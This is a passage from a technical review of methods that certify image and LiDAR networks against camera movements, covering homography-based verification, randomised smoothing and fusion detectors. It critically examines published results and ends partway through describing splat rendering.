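The method grew out of work on shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing (slanting) an image in 2D. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, put the transformation in front of the network as an extra layer and gave both to a mixed-integer solver. Their encoding lists whole-pixel shifts one by one, and these could be checked without a solver by running the network on each. To cover shifts by fractions of a pixel, they also let every pixel vary independently within a fixed radius, which allows impossible images. They tested the method on 100 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, the solver finished 63 digits within the time limit of 200 seconds each and proved none of them robust.

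*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader and colleagues, 2019) presented DeepG, a system that bounds each pixel from below and above by a straight-line function of a transformation parameter such as the rotation angle, so the verifier can take into account that all pixels share one angle. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) built each bound from two line segments instead of one. For 10° rotations, this raised the share of digits proved robust on a small convolutional network from 20% to 48%, with the same verifier.

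Splitting the range into pieces helps even more. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, reorganised DeepG's calculations so that a graphics processor can handle all pixels at once. For rotations of up to 30° either way, they certified 86% of digits with pieces of 6° and 98% with pieces of 1°, including every digit that the network classified correctly. With 1° pieces, the time per digit fell from 211 seconds to 0.4. Larger colour photographs remain difficult. On the TinyImageNet dataset, they certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5° either way.

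In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a verifier fast enough to use during training and were the first to verify a driving network against 2D transformations. Its speed comes from looser limits. Cohen and colleagues found that, on a network trained without it, this verifier certified at most 23% of small photographs of objects for 10° rotations, while their own verifier certified 65%.

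When a camera rolls about its viewing direction, the image rotates by the same angle, so all these results about rotation also apply to roll, but not to pitch or yaw. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels turns 5° to the right, an object that ends up 300 pixels to the right of the image centre looks 3% shorter than before, while one that ends up 300 pixels to the left looks 2% taller. No combination of shifts, rotations, scaling and shearing can do this, because they stretch every part of the image alike.

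### From a camera movement to a homography

A homography is a mapping between two images that keeps straight lines straight. According to MIT's *Homographies*, a textbook chapter, it connects two views without any knowledge of the scene's 3D structure in two cases: when the scene is flat and when the camera only rotates. Durand and colleagues brought this mapping into neural network verification in 2026. They use the standard formula

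H = K(R − t nᵀ/d)K⁻¹

To see where it comes from, let X be a point on the flat surface, in the coordinates of the original camera. The surface consists of all points with nᵀX + d = 0, where n is the direction perpendicular to it and the size of d is its distance from the camera. After the camera moves, the same point has the coordinates RX + t, where R describes the rotation and t the shift. Since −nᵀX/d equals 1 everywhere on the surface, multiplying t by it changes nothing:

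RX + t = RX − t(nᵀX)/d = (R − t nᵀ/d)X

The matrix K⁻¹ turns an original pixel into a viewing ray, and K turns the transformed ray into a pixel of the new view. If the camera only rotates, t is zero and the formula no longer depends on the surface.

For a pure change of height, take a level camera at height h above a flat road and raise it by Δh. With the y axis pointing down, n is (0, 1, 0), d is −h and t is (0, Δh, 0). With semicolons between the rows, the formula gives

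H = [1, 0, 0; 0, 1 + Δh/h, −c_y·Δh/h; 0, 0, 1]

where c_y is the row of the image centre, which is also the horizon. Every road marking moves away from the horizon by the factor 1 + Δh/h. Raising the camera from 1.4 m to 1.6 m moves a marking 10 m ahead from 140 rows below the horizon to 160.

An upright sign that faces the camera at distance D behaves differently. Here n is (0, 0, 1) and d is −D, so

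H = [1, 0, 0; 0, 1, f·Δh/D; 0, 0, 1]

which simply shifts the sign by f·Δh/D rows. The older 2D methods can therefore already handle a pure change of height for both surfaces. Pitch, yaw and forward motion over a road are what require the homography.

Durand and colleagues use Δx for forward, Δy for sideways and Δz for vertical motion, so Δz is their height test. Their z axis points down, so a positive Δz should lower the camera, but the same formula describes a raised camera if z stands for height above the ground. Their printed formulas for all three shifts assume a level camera above flat ground. They also attribute their sideways results to the motion shearing the image, which is true of the ground but not of an upright sign. Their tests of these shifts on traffic signs therefore treat each sign as if it lay on the road.

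### One pixel under yaw

The verifier needs the value of each pixel in the new view, so it traces the pixel back to the original photograph. For a yaw of κ, the pixel a columns to the right of the image centre and b rows below it shows what was originally at

u₀ = c_x + f · (f sin κ + a cos κ) / (f cos κ − a sin κ)
v₀ = c_y + f · b / (f cos κ − a sin κ)

In a picture 30 pixels wide with a focal length of 45 pixels, the pixel with a = 10 and b = 6 shows, at a yaw of 2°, the point 11.66 columns to the right of the original photograph's centre and 6.05 rows below it. That point lies between pixels, so the software mixes the values of the four nearest ones. If the edge of a sign runs through this part of the photograph, with a brightness of 0.2 in columns 10 and 11 and 0.9 in column 12, the pixel's new value is 0.2 + 0.66 × 0.7, or about 0.66.

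As the yaw grows from 0° to 2°, the pixel's brightness stays at 0.2 until about 1.2° and then climbs almost steadily to 0.66. A lower limit with two segments, one flat and one rising, can follow this bend closely. The verifier requires the region between the limits to be convex, meaning that it has no dents, so the best upper limit is a straight line from 0.2 at 0° to 0.66 at 2°. At 1.2°, the limits allow any brightness from 0.2 to 0.48, although the true value is 0.2. Splitting the yaw range at 1.2° would close most of this gap.

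### Limits that hold between the samples

The software finds these limits from a handful of sample poses, and a limit that holds at the samples may fail between them. Durand and colleagues adapt the remedy of Batten and colleagues, which uses a Lipschitz constant, a cap on how fast a quantity can change:

1. Compute the pixel's value at several poses in the range B, and fit the tightest limits that hold at all of them.
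2. Let J be the amount by which the pixel's value goes beyond a limit. J is negative where the value stays inside.
3. Calculate L, a rate of change that J can never exceed.
4. Between neighbouring samples κ₁ and κ₂, J can then be at most ½[J(κ₁) + J(κ₂) + L(κ₂ − κ₁)]. Split the interval and sample again wherever this figure is too high.
5. Move the limit outwards by the largest J found at any sample plus a small tolerance.

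In the yaw example, the pixel's brightness changes by at most 0.59 per degree and the upper limit rises by 0.23 per degree, so L is 0.82. The brightness equals the limit at 0° and is 0.023 below it at 0.1°. Between these angles, the formula still allows the brightness to exceed the limit by up to 0.029. Taking the second sample at 0.025° instead of 0.1° reduces this to 0.007, within the tolerance of 0.01 that Durand and colleagues used in their benchmark tests.

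A finite L exists only if the denominator in the yaw formulas stays above zero. In the tested pictures, the denominator reaches zero only at a yaw of 72° or more, far outside any range of interest.

The finished limits go to VENUS, a verifier that encodes the network as a mixed-integer program, much as Tiler does. Durand and colleagues modified VENUS to accept limits that depend on κ.

Their code initially calculated L incorrectly because it left out the slope of the limit itself, which is 0.23 in the example. A correction in April 2026 added it. An L that is too small can make the limits unsound. Durand and colleagues had published the same percentages before the correction, so either the omission did not affect the results or nobody repeated the runs.

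### Results for digits, objects and traffic signs

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the annual verification competition on 100 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects), and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The table shows the share of images with a proof for one network per dataset.

| Camera movement | Range | Digits | Objects | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
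| Roll | 0 to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch | 0 to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw | 0 to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward (Δx) | 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways (Δy) | 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Height (Δz) | 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |
| Average time to compute limits | | 42 s | 1,859 s | 293 s |
| Average time to verify | | 8 s | 41 s | 5,324 s |
| Timeouts | | 0 | 2 | 178 |

The share falls quickly as the range grows. For yaw on digits, it was 76% at 1°, 57% at 3°, 25% at 5° and zero at 10°. All the ranges run in one direction from the original pose. A tolerance of ±5° would need a proof in each direction, and only images that pass both would count.

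Fewer of the same digits had a proof when the network was larger. For 5° of yaw, 25% of digits had a proof with two layers of 256 neurons, 15% with four layers and 7% with six.

Durand and colleagues suggest that roll and sideways motion score well because they are 2D transformations, which networks often see during training. This cannot fully explain the scores, because their formula for a height change is also a 2D transformation, a vertical stretch, yet only 24% of the object photographs had a proof for it. The height result is also hard to apply to a vehicle, because the stretch depends on the ratio of the height change Δh to the starting height h, and the tables don't give h. Raising a camera by 1 m stretches the road by 67% if the camera started at 1.5 m, but by 33% if it started at 3 m.

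The run times were measured on a laptop. For 5° image rotations, the new code computes the limits for a digit in 7 seconds, compared with 88 seconds for a reimplementation of the method of Batten and colleagues. The new code is still slow for driving images. For an object photograph, which contains 3,072 brightness values, it takes about 0.6 seconds per value. At that rate, a one-megapixel colour image would take about three weeks. Cohen and colleagues made DeepG about 300 times faster on photographs of the same size by reorganising its calculations. A similar change might speed up this code too, but it would not make large networks easier to verify.

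### Missing proofs and real failures

A score of 0% can include signs on which the traffic-sign network may be robust, because VENUS ran out of time on 178 of the 600 questions (six movements for each of 100 images) and left them undecided. Similarly, for one of the larger CIFAR-10 networks, VENUS proved 5% of images robust to pitch and timed out on another 47%.

When VENUS does finish without a proof, it has found an image within the pixel limits that changes the network's answer, but that image may not be a view from any camera pose. Batten and colleagues tested 50 digits under a slight shear. With straight limits, the verifier reported counterexamples for 80% of the digits. With two-segment limits, it proved 26% of them robust, so at most 74% can have a real failure, and at least three of the 50 digits had produced false alarms.

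Real failures are easy to tell from false alarms. The solver's answer includes a value for the angle κ, so anyone can warp the photograph by that angle and run the network on the result. If the network misclassifies the warped photograph, the failure is real. Durand and colleagues' tables list only proofs and timeouts, so they do not separate the two.

Some real failures are likely, especially for large angles. The geometry of the tests implies that each picture spans about 36° from side to side, so a yaw of 10° moves a digit by more than a quarter of the picture's width. Durand and colleagues also note that earlier work found the traffic-sign networks fragile even when each pixel changes only slightly.

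These networks are also hard to verify. They are binarised, as Kaulen and colleagues explain, and *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023), which describes the traffic-sign benchmark, reports that only four of the seven tools in that year's competition produced any results on it. Yang and Rinard verified their binarised LiDAR network quickly with a solver for logical formulas, whereas VENUS was designed for ReLU networks. The 0% may therefore be partly due to a poor match between tool and network.

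### What a moved camera does to a cropped sign

The traffic-sign test also differs from use on a real vehicle because it treats each GTSRB picture, which is a close crop, as the camera's whole image. A sign 60 cm wide fills a 36° view only from about 90 cm away.

In a car, the camera is much further from the sign, and a detector usually crops the sign before a classifier identifies it. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the same sign is 30 pixels wide at 20 m. A yaw of 5° moves it by at least 87 pixels, but changes the height of its left edge relative to its right edge by less than a tenth of a pixel. If the detector's box moves with the sign, the classifier receives almost the same crop. If the box is a few pixels off, the classifier receives a shifted crop, the kind of change the older 2D proofs cover.

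A useful proof has to cover the harder question of whether the detector still finds the sign. Cohen and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, name object detection as their next step, with aircraft runways as the target.

### The runway classifier

Durand and colleagues also trained a network to decide whether a runway is visible from a landing aircraft. They reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels to keep verification feasible. On test images, the network found 161 of 187 runways and raised 36 false alarms. For a sample of the correctly classified images, they tried to prove that moving the camera would not change the network's answer. They succeeded for only 16% of the sample with camera shifts of 10 cm, and for 1% with rotations of 1°.

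The figure for 10 cm is surprisingly low. If an aircraft is 100 m above the ground, a 10 cm change of height stretches the view of the ground by 0.1%. In an image of 32 rows, no point moves by more than about 0.016 rows, which changes a pixel by at most 4 grey levels out of 255, and most pixels by far less. The method's own tolerance may matter more. If the runway test used the same 0.01 as the benchmark tests, every pixel could also vary by 2.5 grey levels in either direction, independently of its neighbours. A network without special training can easily fail certification under such variation, even if a 10 cm shift doesn't affect its output in practice. Repeating the test with a smaller tolerance would check this explanation, but would take more computing time.

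### Flatness, hidden objects and image borders

Road markings and traffic signs come closest to meeting the method's assumptions, but vehicles and pedestrians violate them once the camera changes position. If a camera 1.4 m above the road rises by 20 cm, a point on the rear window of a car, 10 m ahead and 1 m above the road, moves down 20 rows in the image. A homography for the road surface treats that point as a more distant patch of asphalt and moves it by only 6 rows. The proof would then cover images that the raised camera never records instead of the ones it does.

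Pure rotations avoid this problem, so a proof for pitch, yaw or roll can cover a photograph of a crowded street, including its pedestrians. But real cameras rarely rotate without also moving. The luggage that tilts a car by 1° also lowers its camera by about 2.5 cm, which shifts an object 10 m away by 2.5 rows and one 30 m away by less than one row. These shifts are small compared with the 17 rows caused by the tilt, but a sound proof must allow for them. Durand and colleagues' formula lets the camera rotate and move at the same time, but their tests changed one quantity at a time. Statistical methods that use a point cloud of the scene can handle objects at different depths.

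Moving the camera can also reveal or hide things. If it moves sideways, a lamp post may block part of a sign, or a child who was behind a parked car may come into view. The original photograph contains no pixels for the newly visible area, so no mapping of that photograph can supply them.

Rotation also leaves part of the image border without data, about a seventh of the width for a yaw of 5° in a picture that spans 36°. Durand and colleagues filled this strip with black in their main tests and tried other fillings on the object photographs. Mirroring the nearby image content raised the share with a proof from 34% to 42% for a yaw of up to 2.5°, but only from 7% to 9% for 5°. The results for the traffic signs did not change. When a driving network works on a crop of the camera image, a better solution is to fill the strip with the real pixels just outside the crop, which the full image usually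 contains.

The lens matters less, provided its calibration is good. Durand and colleagues assume that the lens distortion is known and that the software has removed it. If the stored focal length is 1% too long, the predicted shift for a 5° yaw near the image centre is wrong by about 1%, or 0.9 pixels at a focal length of 1,000 pixels. This error equals an extra yaw of 0.05°, so a slightly wider pose range can cover most of it.

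Some outputs, such as the position of a lane line in the image, should change when the camera tilts. The pixel limits still hold for these outputs, but the verifier has to compare each output with a correct answer that changes with κ.

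## Statistical certificates for camera motion and for camera–LiDAR fusion

A verifier such as VENUS has to reason about individual neurons, so its proofs become harder as the network grows. Randomised smoothing needs no access to the neurons. It runs the network on many randomly altered copies of an input, takes a majority vote, and calculates from the votes how far the input can change before the majority answer might change. If software renders the copies from a 3D point cloud of the scene, the method can also handle objects at different depths, which a homography cannot.

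### From votes to a guaranteed range

Suppose engineers want a guarantee that a network will recognise a stop sign despite changes in the camera's pitch. Software renders the sign from 1,000 camera poses, whose pitch differs from the original by random amounts drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 2.5°. The network classifies 900 of the 1,000 images as a stop sign.

These votes are only a sample, so a standard statistical formula gives a cautious estimate. With 99.9% confidence, the network would answer "stop sign" for at least 86.7% of poses drawn from the bell curve.

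Tilting the camera by α shifts the whole bell curve by α. In the worst case, the network's wrong answers all lie on the side towards which the camera tilts, so it is right at every pitch below some threshold and wrong above it. If 86.7% of the original curve lies below the threshold, the threshold is 1.11 standard deviations, or 2.8°, above the centre. A tilt of less than 2.8° leaves more than half of the shifted curve below the threshold, so "stop sign" is still the most common answer.

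Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, proved the general formula for a camera that moves along or turns about one axis:

|α| < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is a lower limit on the winning answer's share, p_B is an upper limit on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. In the example, p_A is 0.867 and p_B is at most 0.133, which gives 1.11σ.

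Even if all 1,000 votes agreed, the guaranteed range would be only about 6.2°, because 1,000 votes cannot rule out rare failures. A larger σ could extend the range, but the network would have to recognise the sign in more unusual views.

The guarantee applies to the voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, not to a single run of the network. The network misclassified 100 of the 1,000 images, and some of those may have been tilted by only half a degree. A vehicle that relies on the certificate therefore has to run the voting procedure on every image.

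It also needs enough votes, because the formula describes a vote over infinitely many poses. In the example, at a tilt of 2.5°, "stop sign" is guaranteed only 54% of the vote. Against a single rival answer, a vote over 1,000 poses would then fail about 0.3% of the time. A vote over ten poses would pick the wrong answer more than a quarter of the time and tie almost a quarter of the time.

### What 99.9% confidence means

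The 99.9% confidence accounts only for the risk that the sample of votes was misleading. If engineers repeated the procedure on many images, they could expect it to issue a false certificate for at most one image in 1,000. A true certificate holds at every pitch within the range, not just at 99.9% of them. The figure does not mean that the vehicle recognises 99.9% of signs.

Errors add up over many certificates. With 120 images at 99% confidence each, engineers can expect up to 1.2 false certificates. To be 99% sure that all 120 are true, they need about 99.99% confidence for each. In the stop-sign example, this higher confidence narrows the range only slightly, from 2.9° to 2.7°.

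A safety case has to deal with a larger uncertainty, because the test images are only a sample of what the vehicle will meet. If 98 of 120 randomly chosen images receive certificates, the share among all such images could plausibly be between 74% and 88%. Raising the confidence of each certificate does not narrow this interval. That requires more test images, which must resemble the roads on which the vehicle will drive.

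### Camera motion smoothing in a simulated room

Hu and colleagues tested their method on MetaRoom, a dataset they built in the Webots robot simulator. It contains 20 household objects, each on a small table in an otherwise empty room, and a coloured point cloud of the whole room with points 2.5 mm apart. To render a view, software projects the points into the camera and gives each pixel the colour of the nearest point that lands in it, so near objects correctly hide far ones as the camera moves.

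The network has to name the object. The test set has 120 images, taken from six directions around each object and from 2.8 m away. The training views differ from every test view by at least 15°. The table shows the results for two standard image classifiers, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, with 1,000 votes per image and 99% confidence. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and with a guarantee over the whole range.

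| Camera movement | Range | ResNet-18, accuracy | ResNet-18, certified | ResNet-50, accuracy | ResNet-50, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward or back | ±10 cm | 84.2% | 81.7% | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Sideways | ±5 cm | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 70.8% |
| Height | ±5 cm | 89.2% | 81.7% | 94.2% | 89.2% |
| Roll | ±7° | 95.8% | 88.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| Pitch | ±2.5° | 95.0% | 86.7% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
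| Yaw | ±2.5° | 92.5% | 91.7% | 99.2% | 96.7% |

In every row, σ equals the range, so an image needs a winning share of at least 84.1% if a single rival takes the rest. That requires roughly 870 of the 1,000 votes.

The certificates are close to the best possible. Hu and colleagues also tested the smoothed classifier on 100 random poses per image and counted an image as a failure if the classifier got any of them wrong. Accuracy on this test is an upper bound on the true accuracy over the whole range. For ResNet-18 and forward movement, the certified accuracy and the test accuracy were both 81.7%. The gap was widest for ResNet-50 and sideways movement, where the true accuracy lies between 70.8% and 80.0%.

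In this test, voting improved the networks' accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, good certificates require a network trained on images with the same random camera movements. Without that training, ResNet-50's certified accuracy for forward movement was 55.8% instead of 81.7%.

These ranges are large enough to matter for vehicles. The pitch range is close to the ±2.8° needed to cover loading, braking and monitor error in the earlier calculation. Moving the camera by 5 cm shifts an object 2.8 m away in the image as much as moving it by 54 cm shifts an object 30 m away, so the height range is more generous than it looks. But naming one object on a table is much easier than finding every pedestrian in a street, and nobody has published comparable certificates for street scenes.

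Each test changed only one quantity. For combined movements, Hu and colleagues proved that the total shift is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, each first divided by its own σ. For the luggage that tilts a car by 1° and lowers its camera by 2.5 cm, the σ values from the table give a combined shift of √(0.4² + 0.5²) = 0.64 standard deviations, so a winning share of 74% would be enough. The votes would have to come from poses that vary in both pitch and height. The formula also requires the camera to turn about one fixed axis, since rotations about different axes do not simply add.

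### The views a moving car does not have

A car's camera records one image at a time, but the vote needs hundreds of images from slightly different poses. Hu and colleagues could obtain such images by moving a robot arm with a camera in its hand. With ten votes per decision, the smoothed classifier did slightly better than the network alone for small camera shifts. For rotations, it classified at most one more of the 114 test images correctly. Hu and colleagues issued no certificates in this real-world test.

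A car cannot move its camera to capture other views before every decision, so it would have to render them from a dense, coloured point cloud of the street as it is at that moment, including surfaces that the camera cannot see. At 30 images per second and 1,000 votes per image, it would also have to run the network 30,000 times a second. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the point cloud may be hard to obtain and that certification takes a lot of computing.

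*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses photographs instead of a point cloud. It renders the views from a neural radiance field, a network that learns an object's colours and densities from photographs taken around it. Its method, ViewRS, adds noise to all six pose numbers and reports one average radius for all six. This radius mixes angles with distances, so it is useful for comparing networks but does not translate directly into a mounting tolerance.

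### Noise on the pixels

A vehicle can easily add noise to the pixels of a single photograph. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, therefore vote over noisy copies of one image, and they use other camera poses only when they prepare the certificate:

1. Divide the pose range into closely spaced poses α₁, α₂, …, α_N and render the image xᵢ at each.
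2. Run the network on noisy copies of each image and calculate p_A and p_B, as before. The same formula now limits how much the pixels may change before the winner might lose.
3. Check that neighbouring images are similar enough:

max √(½ Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁)²) < (σ/2) · min (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The sum runs over all the colour values in the image. The left side takes the largest change between neighbouring poses, and the right side takes the network's smallest margin at any pose.

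The factor ½ comes from how the images are rendered. If two neighbouring poses are close enough together, each pixel in an image taken between them has the same colour as in one of the two neighbouring images. Each pixel therefore adds to the distance from at most one neighbour. The squared distances to the two neighbours add up to the squared distance between the neighbours, so the smaller one is at most half of it.

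A numerical example shows why the poses have to be so close. Suppose the noise has σ = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the network gives the right answer for 99% of the noisy copies. The right side is then 1.16. If one pixel switches from asphalt to white paint, each of its three colour values changes by about 0.7, and the left side is 0.86. If two pixels switch in the same step, the left side is 1.21 and the check fails. An upright lamp post seen by a level camera is worse, because during a yaw its whole edge enters the next column of pixels at once. Dividing the range more finely cannot separate these changes. A real camera would blend the colours at the edge gradually, which the rendering method does not model.

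The table shows the certified accuracy of ResNet-50 on MetaRoom for three noise levels. Each range is a tenth as large as in the earlier test.

| Camera movement | Range | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward or back | ±10 mm | 19.8% | 22.3% | 14.0% |
| Sideways | ±5 mm | 0% | 19.2% | 11.7% |
| Height | ±5 mm | 5.8% | 18.3% | 11.7% |
| Roll | ±0.7° | 0% | 13.3% | 9.2% |
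| Pitch | ±0.25° | 4.2% | 14.2% | 11.7% |
| Yaw | ±0.25° | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.8% |

Weak noise gives too small a margin, and strong noise hides the object. Even the middle level amounts to about 128 grey levels out of 255. Hu and colleagues placed a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of the classifier, which raised certified accuracy to 39.2% for forward movement of ±10 mm.

The abstract describes this result as approximately 80% certified accuracy with only 30% of the image frames. The 80% is a ratio to the certified accuracy of camera motion smoothing, which was 49.1% in the same comparison. For ±20 mm, the ratio fell to 63%. Both methods used the same base network in this comparison, whereas the 2022 networks had trained on random camera movements. With that training, camera motion smoothing certified 81.7% of the images over ±10 cm. Pixel noise without the denoiser certified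 14.2% over that range.

For ±10 mm, the new method rendered about 3,500 images, compared with 10,000 for camera motion smoothing. But if each image gets 10,000 noisy copies, as the method seems to require, the network runs 35 million times per certificate instead of 10,000. Each certificate also depends on 3,500 separate estimates, so 99.9% confidence in the whole certificate requires much higher confidence in each estimate. All this computation happens before the vehicle drives, which makes it more acceptable than a delay while driving.

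Hu and colleagues also relax the need for a full point cloud. They can work out how closely to space the poses from a single depth scan at the original pose, provided that any newly visible surface lies behind the known surface next to it in the image. A surface that enters at the edge of the image can break this assumption. The check still needs an image at each pose, about 5,900 for ±10 mm. They list the lack of a real-driving test as a limitation.

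### Deterministic proofs in the same room

In 2023, Hu, Liu and Zhao developed a deterministic method for verifying networks against camera motion, so its proofs have no probability of error. A simplified form of the problem became the verification competition's MetaRoom benchmark, whose typical ranges are only 0.01 mm for movement and 0.00025° for rotation. Even in an image that spans just 30°, a rotation of 0.00025° shifts the scene by less than 0.0005 pixels.

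The two networks have four and six convolutional layers and up to 7.4 million parameters. Kaulen and colleagues list these results for the 100 questions in the 2025 competition:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| CORA | 92 | 5 | 3 |
| NNV | 93 | 2 | 5 |
| nnenum | 50 | 1 | 49 |

PyRAT proved 97 of the 100 properties, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to five, so the two tools contradict each other on at least two properties. Rounding is a likely cause. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth, they counted two wrong results for PyRAT in the main track, possibly these two.

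The high success rate is weak evidence about realistic camera movements, because a range of ±1 cm is 1,000 times as wide as the benchmark's typical range, and ±0.5° is 2,000 times as wide. An engineer could divide ±1 cm into 1,000 pieces and prove each separately, but a single piece without a proof would leave a gap in the guarantee. The competition allows an average of up to 3.6 minutes per question, so 1,000 pieces could take as long as 60 hours for one image and one axis. The statistical method needs similarly fine steps when noise is added to the pixels. It uses 3,500 poses over ±10 mm, which are less than 0.006 mm apart. Adding noise to the pose instead avoids these steps, which is why this approach covers much larger ranges.

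### Detectors that combine a camera and a LiDAR

Driving systems need boxes around vehicles as well as labels, and many combine a camera with a LiDAR. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) presented the first certificates for camera–LiDAR object detectors. The method adds noise to the pixels and LiDAR point coordinates, runs the detector many times and takes the median of each output, such as the confidence score or the width of the box.

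The certificate rests on percentiles instead of votes. Let M_x be the largest change in the image between neighbouring test positions and M_p the largest change in the point cloud, and let σ_x and σ_p be the corresponding noise levels. The median confidence at any position in between is then at least as high as a lower percentile at one of the test positions:

percentile = Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²))

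If the image changes by 0.4σ_x and the point cloud by 0.3σ_p, the square root is 0.5 and the formula gives the 31st percentile. The detection guarantee requires the lowest such value over all test positions to be at least 0.8. The box guarantee uses lower and upper percentiles for every coordinate to calculate the smallest possible overlap with the true box, which must be at least 50%.

Huang and colleagues kept the sensors fixed and moved the car in front of them, either turning it by up to 30° in each direction or shifting it along the road from 10 m to 15 m away. Each test used 62 CARLA scenes that varied in location, the car's colour, and the presence of buildings and pedestrians. The training data came from the same simulated town. For the ±30° range, they used 600 steps of 0.1° and 1,000 noisy runs per step. The table shows the share of scenes with a certificate.

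| Detector | Sensors | Detection, ±10° | Overlap, ±10° | Detection, ±30° | Overlap, ±30° | Detection, 10–15 m | Overlap, 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 88.7% | 100% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | Both | 100% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% | 85.5% | 0% |

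The study's headline result for ±30° combines confident detection in all scenes with sufficient overlap in 53.2% of them, but the two figures come from different detectors. FocalsConv was certified for confident detection in all scenes but had no overlap certificates. CLOCs was the only detector with both kinds of certificate at ±30°.

The guaranteed minimum of 99.7% for MVX-Net must be a mistake. No whole number of scenes out of 62 gives that percentage, and a guaranteed minimum cannot be higher than the 93.5% measured for the same smoothed detector when Huang and colleagues searched for its worst angle.

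If the 95% confidence level applies to each scene separately, about three of 62 certificates could be false. The certificates also assume that, within each small step, the image and the point cloud never change by more than they do between the step's ends. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption empirically but did not prove it. A thin reflection that appears and vanishes within 0.1° would violate it. Pixel-wise smoothing instead derives a safe step size from the scene's geometry.

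### If the sensor moved instead

Turning the car ahead by 10° exposes a different side of it, as if the sensors had moved about 2 m around a car 12 m away. This rotation does not imitate a bent sensor bracket, which tilts the sensor and so changes the whole image and almost every LiDAR point, including those on the road and buildings.

This makes M_p much larger. Suppose a scan has 10,000 points at a typical distance of 20 m. A tilt of 0.1° moves each point by 3.5 cm relative to the sensor, and the square root of the sum of the squared displacements is 3.5 m. With the noise level of 0.25 m that suits the turned car, this change is 14 standard deviations, and the formula gives a percentile of practically zero. Steps of about 0.0036° would reduce the change to half a standard deviation. A range of ±1° would take about 560 steps, fewer than the 600 for the turned car, so the computation itself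 is feasible.

Smaller steps do not help when a beam crosses an edge. If a tilt moves a beam from the roof of a car to a wall 5 m behind it, the measured point jumps by 5 m, or 20 standard deviations, however small the tilt. One such jump would reduce the certificate to zero. The outline of a turning car can cause the same jumps, so Huang and colleagues' nonzero results suggest that their calculation included none. Certifying a tilted LiDAR would require a way to compare scans that still works when points jump.

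The overlap requirement would also become harder to meet if the tilt went unnoticed. If a LiDAR is tilted by 1°, the points on a car 30 m away appear 52 cm too high or too low. Even a box that fit these points perfectly would overlap the true box of a 1.5 m tall car by only 48%. A certificate for 50% overlap is then possible only if the detector infers the tilt from something else, such as the slope of the road in the scan.

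### Rotated points and remounted LiDARs

*3DCertify* (Lorenz and colleagues, 2021) and *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) certify networks that recognise objects from point clouds alone. Both methods transform points that a sensor has already recorded, for example by rotating them. Hu and colleagues class *3DCertify* as deterministic and *TPC* as randomised smoothing, and they reuse a theorem from *TPC* for pixel-wise smoothing.

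Such a rotation only approximates a tilted LiDAR. At a distance of 50 m, a car 1.45 m tall spans about 1.7° vertically, so a LiDAR with beams 0.4° apart hits it with four or five beams, depending on the exact tilt. Rotating a recording that has four rows of points never produces the fifth row, and it puts points at angles where the sensor has no beam. A network that passes the rotation test could therefore still fail on a real scan from a tilted sensor.

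Yaw is an exception for a LiDAR that spins about a vertical axis. The sensor measures at the same closely spaced angles all the way round, so turning its mount produces almost the same points as rotating the recording about that axis.

For pitch, roll and height, adding noise to the LiDAR's pose would work better. Software would simulate a new scan for each vote, with each beam landing where it would from that pose. Jumps at edges would not invalidate the certificate, because its formula depends only on the size of the pose shift and the distribution of votes. Hu and colleagues mention LiDAR as a possible extension of camera motion smoothing. This method would need a detailed 3D model of each scene, and the vehicle would again have to vote over scans from poses that its sensor does not occupy.

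## Proofs over reconstructed three-dimensional scenes and generated images

Yang and Rinard could bound every image of their road because they had drawn it with a few formulas. Nobody has such formulas for a real street, but software can build a 3D model of one from photographs, which then works as a formula that turns any camera pose into an image. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, March 2025) showed how to bound that formula's output over a continuous range of poses. The software produces a dark image and a bright one, and every pixel of every view in that range lies between the two. A verifier can then check a network on all images between these bounds. Unlike a homography, the method can handle objects at different depths that hide one another.

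### How a splat scene becomes an image

The scenes consist of Gaussian splats, the soft-edged blobs that VR-Drive also uses. Each blob has a centre μ, a covariance matrix Σ that describes its size, shape and orientation, an opacity o and a colour c. Training adjusts these numbers until the rendered images match the photographs. The renderer colours a pixel u in four steps:

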